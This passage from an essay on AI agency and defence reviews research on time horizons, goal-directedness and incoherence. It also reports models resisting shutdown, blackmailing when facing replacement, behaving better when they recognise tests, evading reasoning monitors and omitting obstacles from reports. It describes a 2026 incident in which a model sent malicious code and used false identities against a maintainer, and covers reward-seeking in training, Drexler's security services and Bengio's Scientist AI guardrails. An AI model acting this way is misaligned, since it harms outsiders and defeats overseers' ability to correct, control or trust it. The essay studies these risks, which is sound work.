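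So the curve has become steeper without jumping, and AI may be part of the reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a separate METR assessment, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. This feedback loop can speed up progress without any new kind of agency in the models.

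Time horizons are also an uneven measure of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take humans longer. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily outside that range. A small improvement in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger one. Someone who saw only the horizons might mistake the first increase for a sudden leap in ability.

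The growth rate is more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were systematically fast or slow. Stronger testers on the harder tasks could still distort the doubling time, but checking this would require data that METR had not released.

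*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* comes closest to finding a jump. It measures the length of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They then estimated that GPT-6 Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all of their tasks, and a single result far above the forecast could also mean the forecast was poor. If the estimate holds up, it matters for safety whether or not there is a threshold, because people monitor agents partly by reading their written reasoning, and an agent that can plan for longer without writing needs to write down less of its plan.

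A smoothly rising average can also hide abrupt gains on individual tasks. METR reports that an agent based on GPT-5, with a time horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average over such tasks rises smoothly as each new model masters a few more of them. It would barely change if a new model also learned to work out how to avoid a shutdown.

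Critics doubt that the curve describes ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The models did worse on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. The growth is real on well-specified tasks with checkable answers. Much cyber defence work is of this kind, but choosing what to defend and when to escalate is not.

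### Ability and effort

Success at long tasks depends on both what a system can do and how consistently it uses that ability for a goal, and the dispute needs to keep the two apart. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them. They first tested a model on the parts of a task to estimate its abilities, then gave it the whole task and compared its result with what those abilities should have allowed.

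As an invented example, suppose random choices would score 10 points on some task, and a model should score 30 given its measured abilities. If it scores 25, it gains 15 of the possible 20 points above random, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A weaker model that should score only 15, and does, has a goal-directedness of 1 because it uses its abilities fully, even though it achieves less.

Everitt and colleagues found that most models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were not fully goal-directed. A model that could measure carefully when that was the whole task might not do so when measuring was only a step towards something else. This fits the degree view well, since the models were goal-directed to partial and differing extents. It also separates ability from persistence, which Soares treats as one fact, though only on short tasks and with models from early 2025. A system might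 complete more long tasks because it has become more capable, not more persistent.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that an agent coped well when the researchers changed a task without making it harder, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. But irrelevant objects that looked like goals still affected its behaviour.

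If Soares is right, agents on long tasks should pursue some target persistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that fails makes the same mistake every time, as it would if it pursued the wrong goal, or a different mistake each time. They call the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias "incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time has the same average squared error, all from variance. A model that answers 10 half the time and 14 half the time has an average squared error of 8, half from each source.

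In every task and model the researchers measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were sometimes more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

This counts against the idea that agents become single-minded as their tasks lengthen, but less than it first seems to. Hägele and colleagues measured failures, while Soares's argument is about successes. Both could be right if the agents that finish long tasks are persistent and the ones that fail have drifted. Incoherence is also measured by comparing attempts. If an agent resists shutdown in half of its runs and complies in the rest, its behaviour varies a great deal, yet each act of resistance could be a competent plan from start to finish, and an operator would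 still have to deal with it.

### Agents that meet an off switch

In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether language models would allow themselves to be shut down (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*). The models were given a short series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some models hardly ever interfered with the shutdown mechanism, while others did so and carried on in as many as 97% of runs, even when explicitly told not to interfere.

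This resistance to shutdown looks like the instrumental goal that the threshold argument predicts, but it has rival explanations. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, pointed out that the models had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later tried clearer instructions of its own, which greatly reduced resistance in many models but did not eliminate it in all.

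Another explanation is that training by reward taught the models to get around whatever stops them from finishing a task. A model might treat the shutdown script like a missing file or a broken link, without representing that it is itself about to be shut down. Soares could fairly say that this is the tendency he worries about, but it would involve no self-model. A third possibility is that a shutdown warning prompts models to imitate the many stories in their training data in which machines refuse to be turned off. Palisade found that models resisted more when warned that they would never run again. Either a self-model or imitation would explain that, but a general habit of removing obstacles would not.

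Researchers could test whether a model that disables a shutdown script is responding to the threat to itself or just removing an obstacle. They could replace the shutdown with an equally disruptive event that doesn't involve the model, such as a script that deletes the remaining problems. If the model disables both scripts equally often, a general habit of removing obstacles would be enough to explain its behavior. If it disables the shutdown script far more often, it is probably responding to something about its own situation. Putting the Phalanx gun on a barge to find out what it protects applies the same idea.

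None of these models needed a long planning horizon, since the remaining problems would have taken them minutes. Resistance to shutdown can thus appear where the threshold argument gives little reason to expect it, which counts against treating long-horizon planning as necessary for it. Planning would add resistance that nobody prompted, in situations that look nothing like the training.

The behaviour also stops when the task does, at least for most current agents. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, scored six systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, with separate scores for their behaviour while working on a user's task and while idle. Three task agents averaged about 2.3 to 2.4 while working and 0.6 to 1.9 while idle, and everything they did while idle came from a schedule that someone had set. The scores are weak evidence, since Presgraves was the only rater, relied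 mainly on documentation and built the one system that scored highly while idle. But they fit a familiar product design, whose time limits resemble those of a bounded agent. Those limits restrict an agent less as tasks lengthen from an hour to a week.

### Agents that recognise a test

A self-model can include the fact that someone is testing the system. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI (2026) reported about the same results as before on most of its alignment tests, with fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, the models more often failed to mention an obstacle that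 had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

Greater awareness makes results like these harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of the tests it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fifth of them, the testers will see misbehaviour 8.2% of the time. If it recognises nine-tenths, they will see it 1.9% of the time, although the model's conduct outside the tests is exactly the same. (The percentages are invented.)

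There is some evidence of such a gap. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, put models in a fictional company that was about to replace them and gave them a chance to blackmail the executive responsible. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test. The researchers didn't control which runs fell into which group, so something else may have affected both the statement and the behaviour.

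A model that recognises a test represents its own situation, and this can affect what it does. That is most of what the threshold argument requires of a self-model. A model can recognise a test without having any plan, and doing so isn't in itself a sign of bad intentions, just as a driver who slows down near a speed camera may be generally careful or generally reckless. This ability also appears to have grown from one model to the next, with no version at which it clearly began.

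### The July 2026 incident

The clearest case of an agent acting against people outside its test occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

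To test whether the model attacked because it took the maintainer for part of the exercise, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. When the researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

The replays weaken the excuse but don't remove it, because the model may not have believed what it was told. They are stronger evidence against the hope that a model which can recognise harm will avoid it, since the model had the relevant knowledge and it made no difference to the attack rate. Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness depends on the same distinction between having a model of the world and using it to choose actions. Here the agent didn't use knowledge that should have restrained it.

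Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said that they were being tested. Their behavior may have improved, or they may have become better at recognizing a scenario that was by then unusual and suspicious. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Soares's account fits the incident fairly well. The maintainer was blocking the agent's task, and the agent treated a person as an obstacle. It had to represent what another person would believe and do, and choose deceptive actions accordingly, which no interceptor can do. But the published account can be explained without assuming that the agent was protecting itself or gathering power for later. Planning and wide affordances are therefore enough for an agent to do serious harm to outsiders, even without a drive for self-preservation.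 The operators chose those affordances, and without internet access the same model could not have reached the project.

### How training moves a system along the scale

Builders of a bounded agent might accept all this and aim for a model persistent enough to be useful but not enough to be dangerous. However, training can shift the model as they work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) examined whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please whoever or whatever grades them. Ordinary behaviour can't show this, because a good answer usually satisfies both the user and the grader.

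Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one action and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it took. Later versions more often took the action the grader would reward.

To side with the grader in this way, the model needs some representation of its own situation, because it has to connect what it has learned about the grader with its own next answer. The experiment suggests that the tendency to act on that connection grew during training, as we would expect if goal-directedness is a matter of degree. It covers only one run of one model, in a form that OpenAI did not release, and safety training might weaken or redirect the tendency. But it shows that two versions of a system with the same architecture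 and permissions can differ in what they are trying to achieve, so testing the earlier version would not have told an engineer enough about the later one.

Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since tried to explain why a trait spreads during such training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework which predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

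As a simplified example, which is not their mathematics, suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts, divided evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 1,000 attempts. With a thousand kinds of task, it can do so in only ten. Working out what the grader rewards, and doing that, is useful in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. Greater variety therefore favours this general strategy over narrow tricks. Honest effort at each task is also a general strategy, so variety doesn't favour reward-seeking over honesty unless the grader can be fooled.

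The prediction still needs testing on large models. If it holds, it poses a particular problem for defence. A developer whose agent must cope with attacks nobody has seen before has good reason to train it on the widest possible range of tasks, because an agent trained on a narrow range would be easier for an attacker to surprise.

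## Drexler's security services and today's AI cyber defence

A defence against unfamiliar attacks could use many specialised AI services instead of one agent trained on everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes building each service for a task such as translating a text, designing a circuit or testing a program. Together, the services could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could do, including protecting people from such an agent.

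### Preparing before the attacker exists

Drexler's plan depends on very capable services arriving before independent superintelligent agents. He expects this order because developers can automate AI research with specialised tools and don't need an AI that rewrites itself. For a while, defenders would have advanced AI and no equally advanced opponent.

They would use that time to run a contest in simulation between AI systems that design attacks and AI systems that design defences. The simulated physics favours the attackers, but the defenders can have far greater resources. Once the defenders can block the attacks by a wide margin, people build the winning defences before anyone needs them. From then on, the services watch for threats and act against them. They mainly watch physical capabilities, to put an upper limit on what each untrusted party could do.

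As an invented example, suppose defenders have seen 40 of a hostile group's attack drones and allow for 60 more they may have missed. If the simulations showed that 300 interceptors can stop 100 drones in the worst case, the defenders need 300 within range. They don't need to know what the group wants, or whether its leader is a person or an AI. This is why Drexler thinks the plan could work even if nobody has learned how to give an AI human values.

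He also doubts that superintelligence alone would let a hostile AI take over. The ability to break into any computer is decisive only if nobody else has it and nobody has fixed the flaws it relies on. In a prepared world, others might already have looked for the flaws the AI would exploit.

### What machines decide and what people decide

Drexler separates tactical decisions, which are fast and local, from strategic ones, which guide action over a long time. He expects competition to push people to hand tactical decisions, such as when to launch a defensive missile, to machines, because a slower side loses. He sees little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed.

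Interceptor crews already divide the work this way. People decide where a ship goes, which speeds count as threatening and when to switch Phalanx to automatic mode, and the gun then determines when to fire. A navy has time to decide whether to send the ship, but a sailor doesn't have time to approve every shot at a very fast missile.

Drexler argues that people would gain little by handing strategic decisions to AI, since a system that can make an excellent decision can also list excellent options. A quick response doesn't require quick strategy either. For example, American planners revised their nuclear strategy over decades, although it provides for an immediate counterstrike. If taken by surprise, a leader could quickly choose by instinct from a list of good options.

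The weak point is the set of options the AI gives the human to choose from. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had the final say and about a minute to decide, but most of what they knew came from the computer that had made the mistake. A leader with two minutes to choose among three AI-written options would be in a similar position. Drexler's partial answer is to have several different systems propose plans and others criticise them. He also wants developers to score advice by how well it would work if people followed it.

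Suppose plan A would prevent ten break-ins, and managers accept such plans half the time. Plan B would prevent eight, and they accept it nine times in ten. An adviser trained on the break-ins actually prevented recommends B, because B prevents 7.2 on average and A prevents 5. This training also rewards the adviser for persuading managers. An adviser trained on what each plan would achieve if adopted recommends A, and its training doesn't reward persuasion. Drexler warns that competition may still favour advisers whose messages appeal to people.

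### Tropisms and wills

A plant bends towards light without planning to. Biologists call this a tropism, and Drexler borrows the word for tendencies of whole systems. Companies keep software that works and scrap software that destroys itself, so the programs that survive tend not to destroy themselves. Across the economy, AI will gain resources and become more capable in much the same way, through many separate jobs, each with its own local purpose. It is sometimes useful to talk about what an economy "wants", but that doesn't mean anyone planned the result.

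Drexler says an agent has a "will" if it plans to control outcomes in the world for the sake of an overarching goal. He argues that such an agent develops instrumental goals like self-preservation only if its final goal is broad and long-lasting enough. A translation program's goal is complete once it has translated the current sentence, so having more computers next year would not help it, however intelligent it became. Trying to acquire them would waste resources, and training for efficiency should therefore tend to remove such behaviour.

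A security service stops an intruder from altering a program but lets the administrator replace it with an upgrade. An agent that wanted to preserve its current goals would have a reason to resist both the intruder and the administrator.

Tropisms can also do harm. Suppose ten firms sell defensive AI, and three of the products are hard to uninstall. Five years later those three might have most of the market, although nobody intended it. The heating controller learned to lock its own cover in a similar way, by keeping what had worked. Owners may struggle to remove a defence even if it has no will and so won't scheme to stay in place.

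### Bounds matter more than the absence of agency

Drexler's proposed services can include agents. He says they must include the service of developing useful agents with "stable, bounded capabilities", and that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". His proposal depends on each part keeping to a limited task and on the parts not combining into something with unlimited aims.

The degree view supports this, since on that view engineers can give a repair service enough planning to mend a program without giving it the persistence to run a ten-year campaign. On the threshold view, once a service has a self-model and can plan over long periods, engineers can't rely on its modest job description and have to show that its goals stay inside the job.

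Drexler's argument about wasted resources is strong for short tasks, but the waste can become a gain on long ones, as the earlier example of breaking into extra computers showed. This is a difficulty for his last two steps, surveillance and protection, because they never end.

Drexler can reply that a permanent watch consists of short jobs, such as scanning one network today or checking one patch. That works well if every job starts afresh, but if today's scan leaves notes for tomorrow's, a chain of short jobs could pursue a long-term aim. Drexler recognises this kind of danger. He says connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that the conditions for avoiding it need further study. His account therefore leaves open whether the middle region is stable.

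### AI systems that find and repair flaws

Cyber defence is the closest thing in use today to Drexler's security services. DARPA, the American military's research agency, has run two competitions for systems that defend software without human help. In the first, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, the systems relied heavily on fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes these systems as rigid, highly engineered pipelines. They were fairly close to interceptors, since their makers had laid out the steps beforehand.

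The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, added language models. A typical system finds an input that crashes a program, reads the surrounding code, writes a patch and tries the input again. A flaw can involve several files, so repairing it may require reasoning about how distant parts of the program work together. Language models can plan this work and choose which tools to use.

According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not intervene after deploying their systems. The organisers assigned new software while the systems ran and checked the patches by hand after the competition. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, lists time limits of 6 and 12 hours for the final round, though Cybersecurity Dive reports that each team had four hours of computing time. The systems ran in an isolated environment, so a bad patch could not break a hospital's computers.

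DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (August 2025) named Team Atlanta the winner. The organisers had planted flaws in real software. The teams together did much better in the final than in the semifinal a year earlier, whose results appear in the *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 |
| Flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) |
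| Flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) |

The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and Axios reports that they took an average of 45 minutes to patch a flaw. The totals count a flaw if any of the seven finalists found it, so a single system may have done much worse. Together, the finalists left 27 of the 70 planted flaws unpatched. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, concludes that such systems can work on real software at scale but that their reliability still lags behind their technical ability.

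Google's Big Sleep looks for software flaws, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites its discovery of previously unknown ones in widely used software. A system can find flaws without permission to change anything. Another Google system, CodeMender, also writes repairs. Google reported in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects over six months, and that Google researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it. By July 2026, customers could use CodeMender as a managed service, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. It checks whether a suspected flaw is real by building and running attacks on the customer's software, but only inside isolated environments that the customer manages.

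Other systems in 2026 report the flaws they find to the software's maintainers. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, describes a free scanner that uses Mythos and other Claude models to send maintainers reports with proposed fixes. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that Athena, a system from the security company Chainguard, confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one project during a six-hour run with Mythos. Most of these flaws let an attacker run code without logging in. OpenAI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and drafted a patch for each.

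At that scale, human attention is scarce. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. That is still an average of more than 16 serious reports per project, and volunteers maintain many such projects in their spare time.

*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that benchmark scores often don't distinguish between stopping a crash and fixing the flaw behind it. Suppose a program crashes when someone uploads a file with a very long name. A patch that rejects long names on the upload page stops that crash, but an attacker could still trigger the flaw by sending the same file by email.

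In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave two leading models of mid-2026 six serious, complicated flaws to repair. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and left the program's other behaviour unchanged, which the models rarely achieved. Some patches passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to do damage or hide a flaw than to fix it. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and newer models may do better, but the result supports having a skilled person review the AI's patches before release.

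### Planners inside a small envelope

These systems resemble interceptors in their limits. They have a definite task, many work for hours at most, and they usually act on a copy of the software or produce a proposal for someone else to accept. But a system is a planner if it reads unfamiliar code, forms a theory about it, builds an attack to test the theory and revises its repair when the attack still works, none of which Phalanx can do.

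Claude Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer in the July 2026 incident, but Anthropic's scanner uses Mythos to help maintainers. The difference is largely in what operators let the model do and which safeguards they leave on. A repair agent that stays in its sandbox may still represent a world outside it, which Phalanx does not.

On the degree view, these systems are a real and useful example of bounded agents, but on the threshold view their record is only weakly reassuring. They have kept to short tasks under close supervision, which tells us little about whether they would stay within their limits if they ran for a month with wide permissions.

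Practice also differs from Drexler's division of decisions. People currently approve individual patches, which are small and local, because the patches are often wrong and there is usually time to review them. That time is shrinking. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before maintainers publish a repair. If attacks start arriving within minutes of the first clue, patching will become a tactical decision like firing an interceptor.

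### Why tools turn into agents

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this pressure is general. In the essay, a tool AI only gives people information, while an agent AI acts on it. Branwen thinks agents will win commercially because people become the slowest step in any process that uses a fast tool.

Suppose an AI takes 45 minutes to write a patch and a maintainer takes three hours to review it. An AI ten times as fast would cut the total from 225 minutes to about 185. Keeping the original AI but having a second one do the review in five minutes would cut it to 50. As the AI improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay. People may also stop adding much. Gwern recalls that in chess played by humans with the help of programs, the humans contributed a great deal at first, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided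 games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be better at finding things out, because they can choose what to examine next. CodeMender, for example, can test whether a flaw is real by running the attack, which a tool that only reads code cannot do. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also compares only performance, and an owner worried about the worst a system might do could reasonably prefer a slightly weaker tool.

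A tool might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a planning tool should look for the most effective use of its owner's resources, which include the tool itself. If a hospital with two security staff asks how to protect its network, the plan that looks best may be to give the AI an administrator's password.

Planning helps a defender more when the attacker adapts. For example, a network might have three flaws that each let an intruder onto a web server, causing 5 units of damage. A fourth flaw does no harm by itself, but lets anyone on the web server reach patient records, causing another 100. The defender can repair only one flaw tonight. A system that ranks flaws by immediate harm repairs one of the first three, so the attacker uses another to get onto the server and then reaches the records, causing 105 units of damage. A system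 that looks two steps ahead repairs the fourth flaw instead, which limits the damage to 5.

However, that planning is about the network and doesn't require a self-model or a wish to stay switched on. A separate service could calculate the attacker's routes and give a person a short list of repairs. Competition strongly favours looking ahead, but that isn't a reason for the program that does it to also hold the passwords and decide how long to keep running.

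*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) accepts that very high intelligence doesn't strictly require an agent. An AI could just answer questions or pursue only immediate results. The paper still expects the most influential systems to be fully autonomous, because human oversight is slow and expensive. Cheaper AI also encourages both cyber attackers and defenders to use far more of it, so neither can relax once today's models become cheap.

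They add that even an AI that only answers questions affects the world through its answers. If it aims to make accurate predictions over time, it has some incentive to make the world easier to predict. An adviser that forecasts break-ins, for example, could improve its accuracy by persuading its owner to disconnect the network.

Drexler's report points out that a thousand copies of a defensive system don't each have to learn on the job. A central team can collect what happened to all of them, train a new version, test it and send it out. If an attacker fools one copy with a new trick, the other 999 may be ready for it within a day. This gives a defence much of the benefit of adaptation without letting the deployed systems change themselves between updates. It doesn't help the copy that meets the trick first, which matters if the attacker needs to succeed only once.

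Checking also works better when the critics differ. Suppose a bad patch has a 30% chance of getting past any one critic. If five critics err independently, it gets past all of them about once in 400 tries. If all five run on the same model and share a blind spot, the chance could still be 30%. Drexler argues that variety also makes it hard for AI systems to collude, which is plausible, but a few companies supply the models behind most current systems.

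After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Drexler looked back at his report and thought AI had developed much as his services model suggested, with one general technology doing many separate jobs. But he conceded that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and he now thought their development likely. He also said that a model without goals of its own could play the part of an AI planning to conquer the world if someone prompted it to. He added that competition between AI systems brings out agent-like tendencies over time, as evolution does, and that AI can evolve quickly.

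Drexler still proposed organising AI as an "open agency" of task-focused agents with separate roles, rather than as one powerful agent. He considered the single agent riskier and harder to build than an equally capable organisation. That gives a careful developer a reason to prefer the organisation, but it doesn't remove the pressure Gwern describes on a developer in a hurry.

### When attack outruns defence

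Even a very good defender may lose if the attacker's task is much easier, and in software an attacker needs only one open flaw while a defender has to find them all. But defenders can examine a program before releasing it, and one repair can protect every computer that installs it. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws, a defender who starts early may eventually fix them all. This suits Drexler's plan, and the scanning campaigns of 2026 are a modest version of it.

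Biological defence is harder, because a vaccine still needs trials and factories however quickly an AI designs it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that the attacker could use the delay to release more viruses. Suppose that in an invented outbreak, 100 people are infected at the start and the number doubles every five days, passing 100 million by day 100. If a vaccine normally takes 200 days and AI shortens its design from a month to a day, it still arrives on day 171, too late to make much difference.

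Earlier detection helps much more. Quarantine might contain the 400 infections on day 10, but by day 40 there are 25,600. An interceptor is the wrong model for this threat because it waits for the attack. Drexler would have defenders act beforehand to limit what an attacker can physically do. Against a virus, that could mean watching laboratories, controlling the machines that make DNA, and having protective equipment and factories ready in advance.

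The answer is sound in principle but demanding. A laboratory is easier to hide than a missile base, and stopping most attempts is not enough. If the services have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63%. Drexler concedes that crude security measures might need strong intervention or tight limits on what people may own, and hopes that better design would permit milder measures. He also wants the services to be impartial and truly defensive, because many of today's defences rely on threatening others and so encourage arms races. He leaves open how rival governments would come to trust such a system, and who would control it.

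Preparation may also meet opposition. A country that made a secret advance in computer chips could have much stronger AI than its rivals before any shared defence existed, and might see little reason to build one. Events have not quite followed the order Drexler expected in 2019, because capable services and capable agents have arrived together, often in the same model. Today's agents are still far from the superintelligent opponents he had in mind, so defenders have some time to prepare, but some attackers already use the same tools as the defenders.

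## Scientist AI, a defence meant to have no goals

Drexler allowed his security services to include agents, as long as each kept to a limited task. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, wants a defence whose central part has no goals. He and his colleagues proposed it in 2025, under the name Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. That June he launched LawZero, a non-profit that develops the idea, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

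### How it would answer a question

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories, written as statements about causes and effects, that could explain the observations. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right. It averages the predictions of all the theories, giving more weight to those that are short and made the observations likely. Each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves its starting weight.

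Suppose an unknown device starts sending data across a hospital's network at night. It could be a new infusion pump or an intruder's laptop. If the laptop theory takes three more bits to write down, it starts with an eighth of the pump theory's weight. If the traffic is 72 times as likely to come from an intruder's laptop as from a pump, the laptop theory ends up with nine times the weight of the pump theory, or a probability of 90%. (These figures and those that follow are invented.)

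The inference machine stores nothing between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. The design gives it no built-in situational awareness and no persistent goals. According to the proposal, pursuing a goal requires a lasting record of that goal, which a system that starts afresh with each question cannot keep.

Scientist AI's training data would separate "someone wrote that X" from "X is true". If an intruder wrote in an email that an attachment was harmless, the data would record only that someone wrote this. This is useful in defence, where opponents lie. It also addresses Bengio's worry that language models, which learn to continue text as a person would, may pick up human aims such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people write what they write.

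### Checking an agent's actions

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would check another AI's actions before they take effect. The world model generates plausible readings of a safety rule, and the inference machine estimates the probability that the proposed action breaks the rule under at least one of those readings. The guardrail blocks the action if that probability exceeds a set limit.

In the hospital, a defence agent might propose to disconnect the device. This has a 0.1% chance of seriously harming a patient if the device is a laptop, and a 30% chance if it is a pump. Weighting these by the 90% probability of a laptop and the 10% probability of a pump gives 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action. A system that used only the more likely theory would have estimated 0.1% and allowed it.

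However, blocking may be the worse choice. If leaving an intruder on the network has a 20% chance of harming a patient, doing nothing carries a risk of 18%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use a rule that takes this into account. With *p* as the probability of harm if the action goes ahead and *q* as the probability if it doesn't, the guardrail blocks the action when

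log( *p*/(1 − *p*) ) − log( *q*/(1 − *q*) ) ≥ α

Here α sets how large an increase in the odds of harm people will accept. A value of 0.095 allows an increase of up to about 10%.

| Proposal | Risk of harm | Fixed limit of 1% | Comparison with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18% | Not checked | The baseline |
| Cut the device off | 3.1% | Blocked | Allowed |
| Shut down the whole network | 25% | Blocked | Blocked |

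Risk can still build up over many actions that each pass the comparison. If each of 100 actions raises the odds of a disaster by 9%, all of them pass, but together they could multiply the odds by about 5,500 and turn a one-in-a-million risk into one in 180. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment. They assume, without proof, that checking each action keeps the system within that limit.

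### Three properties, each a matter of degree

The 2025 proposal divides agency into three properties: affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it, which includes planning. Goal-directedness here means a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A program that labels photographs as accurately as it can is not, but it would become so if its developers gave cats twice as much weight as dogs.

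According to the proposal, an AI needs all three properties to cause a catastrophic loss of control, so removing any one would prevent most forms of it. Yet each property comes in degrees, as *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also holds. This seems to reconcile the degree and threshold views, since a quantity can vary smoothly and still have a threshold at zero.

For example, suppose danger were the product of three scores, including intelligence and goal-directedness. A system that scores 10 on each has a danger of 1,000. If its goal-directedness falls to zero, the danger is zero however intelligent it becomes. But if its goal-directedness falls only to 0.01, and its intelligence later rises to 10,000, the danger is back at 1,000.

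Training a neural network only approximates the intended result, so Scientist AI will probably keep some slight preference. It would then be safe only if some level of goal-directedness is too low to do harm even in a superintelligent system. Perhaps there is such a threshold, since people with a mild wish for coffee don't take extreme steps to get it. But describing the three properties as matters of degree doesn't establish that one exists. The proposal partly allows for the problem by also restricting affordances, on the grounds that agency "is not binary but comes in degrees".

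### Different ways to be bounded

The three properties show that defences which all seem "limited" are limited by different things.

| System | Intelligence | Affordances | Goals | What keeps it within bounds |
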